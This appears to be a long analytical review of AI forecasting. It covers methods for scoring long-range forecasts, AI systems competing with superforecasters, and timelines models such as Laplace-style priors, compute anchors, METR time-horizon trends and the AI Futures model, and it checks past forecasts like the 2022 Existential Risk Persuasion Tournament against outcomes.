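### Finding a thousand comparable questions

An organiser could build the list by picking six unlikely events, such as a coup or a default on the national debt, and asking whether each will happen next year in each of about 190 countries, which makes about 1,140 questions. But the events would need to be reasonably independent, and one financial crisis can cause several defaults, so the organiser might need several years of results to compensate.

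A forecaster who passed would have shown that they don't exaggerate the risk of coups and defaults. If exaggeration is a general habit, they might not exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe either, but we can't check that without a list of AI catastrophes to forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's enormous numbers therefore overstate the statistical difficulty. The main difficulty is knowing whether skill on one set of questions transfers to another. The statistics are easier still for the arrival of advanced AI, since many forecasters give it a substantial probability within a few decades, but finding comparable questions is just as hard.

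### Grading forecasters against each other

If the answer to a question can't be checked for decades, a tournament organiser might reward forecasters for something that can be measured sooner. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that rewards forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' answers.

Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers could encourage accuracy rather than copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that people who can't talk to each other need an answer they can all expect the others to give. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. To predict a group of careful people, a forecaster then has to do the same careful work.

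Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters either to reciprocal scoring or to an ordinary scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and other subjects that are hard to score in the ordinary way. The paper suggests that the method could be very valuable even if it improved forecasts only slightly and only over one to five years.

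The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this method assumes that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers.

The second assumption becomes doubtful once the results of a first tournament are public. Suppose the published median for some risk is 3%. In the next tournament, a forecaster studies the question for a month and concludes that 10% is right, but expects most of the others to stay near 3%. That forecaster will earn more by saying 3%. If everyone reasons this way, the forecasts in the second tournament will cluster around 3% and appear to confirm the first.

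An organiser can reduce this problem by keeping earlier results secret. It is harder to make the first assumption hold, because it depends on whether there is useful evidence to find. There evidently was useful evidence on the questions that Karger and colleagues could check. Their experiment can't show that there is any on questions whose answers nobody will know for 30 years, so using the method on those questions again means assuming that its success will transfer.

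### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, organisers of forecasting contests have been testing AI systems alongside people. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that has it search for information, break the question into parts and combine several attempts into one probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one such system estimating the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and answered 7%. A second company's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. As with reciprocal scoring, the agreement is encouraging only if all three forecasts were based on good evidence, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

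Tests on short-range questions are more informative. ForecastBench is a continuing contest in which some questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which require more judgment about one-off events.

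The superforecasters last took part in 2024, however. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would do on today's questions and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, adds that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments showed that teams do better. Both points are fair, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

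Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. The contest shows forecasters the current price on market questions, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none did clearly better, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters' median. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions without adding any information to the market price.

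Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at the same time. The systems can't see the professionals' answers. Because the questions are the same, the luck the two teams share cancels out, as it does for F and G. A negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
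|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals have won every season, but their last two wins were too narrow to rule out luck. In spring 2026, Metaculus calculated a 95% interval for the score difference on 99 shared questions, which ran from −4.9 to 2.4 and so included zero. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

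Some sceptics have changed their minds about AI forecasting. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that they are now close, partly because a system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone, although he notes that such tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests.

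These results are good evidence that AI systems can match skilled people on questions that resolve within weeks or months, on most subjects other than AI progress. They provide no direct evidence about forecasts for 2040. Even if AI systems and superforecasters are equally good at short range, the long-range skill of both is unknown.

AI systems could make some of the missing tests practical, though. Few people would carefully answer 1,100 questions about unlikely events. At $8 a question, an AI system could answer them all for about $8,800, and a second system could answer the same list so that the two could be compared question by question. Organisers would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

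### "If" questions

Policymakers usually want to know what will happen if they do something, and a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over even to these conditional questions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event supposing that another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed to misunderstand what the conditional questions meant. They have improved since, but researchers whom Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

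A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose someone asks whether the economy will be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. The answer may be yes even if electing Democrats doesn't harm the economy, because a weak economy in 2026 would help them win and then continue into 2027. Similarly, if governments restrict AI research only when progress is alarmingly fast, advanced AI might arrive sooner in the futures with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions delay it.

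To estimate the effect itself, a forecaster has to compare futures that are alike in other important respects. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this. Alexander knows of no study of how well it works, and an ordinary study would be difficult because we only see what happened after the choice people actually made.

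The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point, so they can measure the true probability of an outcome and the true effect of the decision. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations for much the same reason. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to predict than a game, but thinks the gap between a system's ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both. Researchers can measure that gap in Freeciv, but they would have to assume it is the same size for elections or AI policy.

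## What do estimates of when advanced AI arrives rest on?

Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by combining quantities that people have measured, such as the growth of computing power, with quantities they have to judge, such as how much computing power would be enough. They do this because nobody can rerun the development of AI many times to see when advanced AI usually arrives. The main kinds of estimate combine measurements and judgments differently, but in all of them the judgments can move the date by years or decades.

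### Counting years of failure

The simplest method uses only the fact that people have been trying to build a machine with human-level abilities since 1956 and haven't succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to reason from such a record. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far, and asked how confident that person should be that it will rise tomorrow.

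For AI, Laplace's method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts from a flat prior over that chance. This is the Beta(1, 1) prior, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *n* years of failure, the chance that next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it does, the chance for the year after is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these chances for *m* years, almost everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

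*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

With 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 10 is 10/81, or 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this calculation for AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI arriving in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson rejected this estimate because the flat prior implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials, the chance for the first ten years falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

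Davidson addresses this by starting with more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and *N* − 1 imaginary failures, the first year has a 1 in *N* chance of success, and the formula becomes *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). To choose *N*, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and chose a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as the central value. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 5.6% if *N* is 100, 2.6% if it is 300 and 0.9% if it is 1,000.

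The record of failure has little effect on the estimate in this version. If *N* is 300, seventy years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The estimate depends mostly on a judgment about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and Davidson calls the arguments behind that judgment "fairly weak".

Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2030. We could instead count each doubling of the computing power used to train the largest AI systems as a trial. Suppose, for illustration, that this computing power has doubled 70 times since 1956. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown by a factor of four to six each year. If it quadruples each year, it doubles twice a year, so the next ten years contain 20 trials instead of 10, and Laplace's rule gives 20/91, or 22%, instead of 12%.

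Davidson made the same kind of change with the more cautious priors, counting percentage increases in total research effort or in computing power. These were the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

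Davidson then gave each way of counting a weight of 30%, assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%. Other choices that seemed plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. Davidson set the weights by intuition and describes many of the inputs as highly subjective.

The method also leaves out most of what people know about AI. Davidson compares the forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on research effort, computing power and whether AGI has been built yet. That person wouldn't know that AI can now write software. Davidson therefore offers the result as a prior to be updated, and updating it requires some other way to judge how close AI is to AGI.

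### Comparing computers with brains

One way to forecast the arrival of advanced AI is to estimate how much computation the human brain does and when computers will match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029.

The best-known version is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had compared how fast brains and computers run. Cotra then projected how much computing power developers would be able to buy and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. The report's median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050.

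People can measure the price of computing and the size of past training runs, but not how much computation advanced AI would need. Estimates for the brain alone differ by factors of many thousands or more, depending on what researchers count. Needing 1,000 times as much computation delays the arrival date by 20 years if the computing power available doubles every two years, but by only five years if it grows fourfold every year.

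Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew faster than Cotra had assumed, and in 2022 Cotra moved the forecast earlier. In 2023, Davidson published a related model that added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. It originally gave a date of about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

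These revisions corrected the measurable part of the models. The rest is the assumption that training on the scale of the brain would produce AGI, which faster growth in computing power does not support. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters have assumed this without demonstrating it, and that nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried to find where it fails.

### Extending a trend

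Since 2025, many forecasters have instead started from what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent figures suggested faster growth.

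To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster must judge how long the horizon needs to be and how fast it will double. When the AI Futures Project built its first model, one forecaster thought that AI could replace the best human programmers once its horizon reached about six weeks, and another chose ten years. Suppose the current horizon is eight hours and doubles every seven months. Six weeks of work, about 250 hours, is then five doublings away, which would take about 3 years. Ten years of work, about 20,000 hours, is eleven doublings away, which would take about 6.5 years.

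In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group's current model predicts AI progress in three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to do all of a leading AI company's programming. In the second, it also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. The model slows the growth in time horizons where money, chips or energy could run short, and speeds it up where AI accelerates research. The forecasters run the model many times, drawing its inputs from ranges they chose. They acknowledge that data support only some of these inputs and call the rest "intuitive guesses".

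One of the most important guesses is whether each doubling will take less time than the one before. The forecasters expect that it will, because an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would, in a sense, have an infinite horizon. In December 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, chose inputs that implied AI could do all the programming by about 2029. When he assumed a constant doubling time and kept the other inputs, the date moved to 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, in line with recent data, it was 2030.

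METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one input could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures model has 33 inputs, while METR's alternative has eight. Having fewer inputs makes it easier to check what drives the result, but forecasters still have to use their judgment to set several of the eight.

Shrinking doubling times had also drawn criticism in 2025, when a computational physicist went through the first version's code. In one of its scenarios, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

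4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. The forecasters' disagreement about six weeks or ten years also hardly matters, because the curve passes both on the way to infinity. The critic then fitted this curve and a gentler one to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted well, but the first reached infinity by 2030, when the second had reached only a few months. Steady doubling and a curve that levels off had the same problem, but here both curves accelerate.

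The critic also found that the forecasters had described fitting a curve to scores on an AI test, but had put their own estimates of the date into the simulation instead. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed those estimates. They corrected several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 reward, but defended using judgment for important factors that nobody has measured. They also argued that publishing an imperfect model lets others see and challenge the reasoning. The critic's work illustrates that benefit, though it doesn't make the dates more reliable.

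The project rebuilt the model in December 2025. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, the median date for an AI programmer better than the best humans moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Little of the change came from new data. About two of the five years came from assuming that early AI assistance speeds up research less than the old model had implied, a difference partly due to a bug in the old model. The forecasters then adjusted the new model's output by hand. Lifland moved the median for full automation of programming from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, and gave a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later.

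Three months later, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### The latest version of the model

The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supplements time horizons with two other ways to estimate when AI will be able to do all the programming. The project now defines that milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

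The forecasters give the most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. In a simplified version, the excess over 1 doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level at which the company would no longer need the engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the company would need an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

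| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until AI does all the programming |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An uplift of 32 is needed | 25 |

Each alternative has some basis. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. The 4 is an average from an April 2026 survey of employees at the AI company Anthropic, and the 3.5 months comes from comparing such surveys over time. The full AI Futures model gives 32 as the uplift needed.

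Employees may misjudge the current uplift from AI tools. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR experiment, using AI tools from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. This shows why a survey of programmers can't settle how large the uplift is. Today's uplift could still be large, because the tools have improved a great deal since the experiment.

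The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that the forecasters associate with fully automated programming. An earlier, cruder calculation started with the leading AI companies' revenue in 2025, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admitted there was "something silly" about this calculation, but gave it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

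All three methods gave similar dates for automated programming, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Agreement between three groups that had not seen each other's work would be stronger evidence.

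Using the model, Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, got a 70% chance that AI will be able to do all the programming by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things nobody has thought of. All these forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. To get the overall chance that AI reaches this level by 2030, a reader would also have to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

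### Asking AI researchers

A survey draws on many people's judgment instead of one forecaster's, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when AI can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

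The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A 50% chance of the first by 2047 therefore implies at least a 50% chance of the second by then. Anyone who gave both dates would contradict themselves. Different researchers answered the two questions, so perhaps none of them did, but a 69-year gap between two such large groups is hard to explain by chance.

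Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. The survey's definition doesn't support this, since it covers only whether people could build the machines. Some of the researchers surveyed may have considered adoption anyway. They may also have thought of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation", and of work at a computer when they read "task".

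The wording of a survey question also affects the estimate. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year in which the chance would reach a given level. A coherent person would give consistent answers to both questions, but according to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in wording can move the estimate for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

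Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in" some number.

The medians also moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 and 2164 in the previous survey, in 2022. AI advanced a great deal in that year, but a 48-year shift shows that the earlier estimate was not precise.

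Survey estimates also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that even they disagreed about basic questions of timing. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to work at those companies.

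The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly. For one question, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimate what share of the panel will eventually say that each fits best. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this figure as a probability and changed the wording after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

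The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose every expert sees a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel calls it "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Now suppose instead that every expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it "rapid". The expected share is 23% in both cases, but the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is 23% in the first case and zero in the second.

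### What counts as arrival

Some forecasts that seem to conflict are about different events. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's work on text-based tasks from their own fields. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

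The measurements are extensive, but the team still had to choose how to project them forward. A success rate that gained 8 percentage points a year would pass 100% in 2029, so the trend can't continue in a straight line. If we assume that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year, the success rate is a little over 90% in 2030, which falls within the team's range.

Even if that forecast is correct, AI may not be able to do most jobs by 2030. The forecast is for work of minimally sufficient quality and doesn't cover physical tasks. Some jobs also require a long series of tasks to go right. If AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step project, it has only a 12% chance of succeeding at all of them, assuming the failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

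The estimates become easier to compare with their targets beside them:

| Source | What has to happen | Central date or range |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | AI does most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality, with 88–97% success | 2030 |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | An AI system meets the site's criteria for AGI | About 2033 |
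| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | People could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

More demanding targets generally have later dates. Forecasting sites need criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this tends to make their targets narrower and their dates earlier. The last two rows differ because of their wording, not because one target is more demanding.

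Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of AI's arrival. AI could first reach a certain level of ability inside one company, then come into wide use, and only later change the economy. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took decades to become much more productive after adopting electricity, but AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet and capable AI could help with its own adoption.

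### How much anyone has checked

Nobody can yet grade these methods on the arrival of AGI itself, but Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of evidence by how robust they are. They give high ratings to the growth of computing power, to the scale of investment, and to the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which are the regular improvements in AI systems as developers use more computing power and data. Specific dates get a low rating. Even a high rating means only that the evidence is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it predicts the date accurately. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

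The review treats the movement toward earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, forecasting sites and models. On Metaculus, for example, the median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But these methods aren't fully independent. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters can read about the models, and the AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

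## How have forecasts about AI turned out so far?

Forecasters have also predicted milestones nearer than the arrival of advanced AI, such as test scores, solutions to famous mathematical problems and company revenue, and many of those predictions can now be checked. In most of the well-known errors, AI improved faster than people expected. It is harder to say how much this proves, because many of the errors may have the same cause.

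### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages over four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are accurate on short-range questions tend to hold particular views about long-range risks.

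There was little persuasion. These were the estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of discussion, the median expert still considered extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

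By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and this is how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
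|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models helped to produce all four results, so the questions were not independent tests. If they had been, we could multiply the four ratios together, and the results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. If the questions amount to only one test, the specialists' advantage is about 3 to 1.

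Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, where they overestimated progress. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about their own field rather than greater knowledge of it.

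Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

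The organisers also found no link between accuracy on these questions and views about long-range risk, with all the correlations close to zero. The scores therefore don't help a reader choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates for extinction.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The paper attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry, but also 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

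AI nearly overtook one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast what AI's time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year, this time for 80% success instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

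In the same survey, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

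These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. If we include it, the chance of AGI by 2039 falls from 25% to about 20%, and the date at which the chance reaches 50% moves from 2050 to about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

Many panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters were more cautious than specialists about AI in 2022, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

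### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people's.

| What was forecast, and by whom | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
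|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

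Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On a steady trend, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles at regular intervals, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The first two steps add only 6 percentage points and the next two add 24, so a forecast that assumes equal gains in points will soon be far too low.

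Out-of-date figures may have added to the problem. Todd dates the three-hour result on software tasks to April, so LEAP's panelists may have been working from a record that AI had already beaten.

Not every forecast Todd reviews was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

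### A million-dollar problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

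In September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (reported by Kakaes in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter).

The researchers' median was only slightly worse than the 5% forecast if we assume that the chance of a solution was the same every year. On that assumption, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. As with the Parkfield forecast, a single surprise doesn't refute the 5%, but it is evidence against it, because someone who had said 50% would have given the outcome ten times the probability.

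The wording of these questions matters too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. That fits LEAP's question, which counts substantial help from AI. Experts gave that a 60% chance of happening by 2040. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open even though the problem is solved. Another Metaculus question, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), asked only whether AI would be the one to solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. Forecasters gave this a 38% chance, so many of them found it plausible, though they had more trouble predicting the date.

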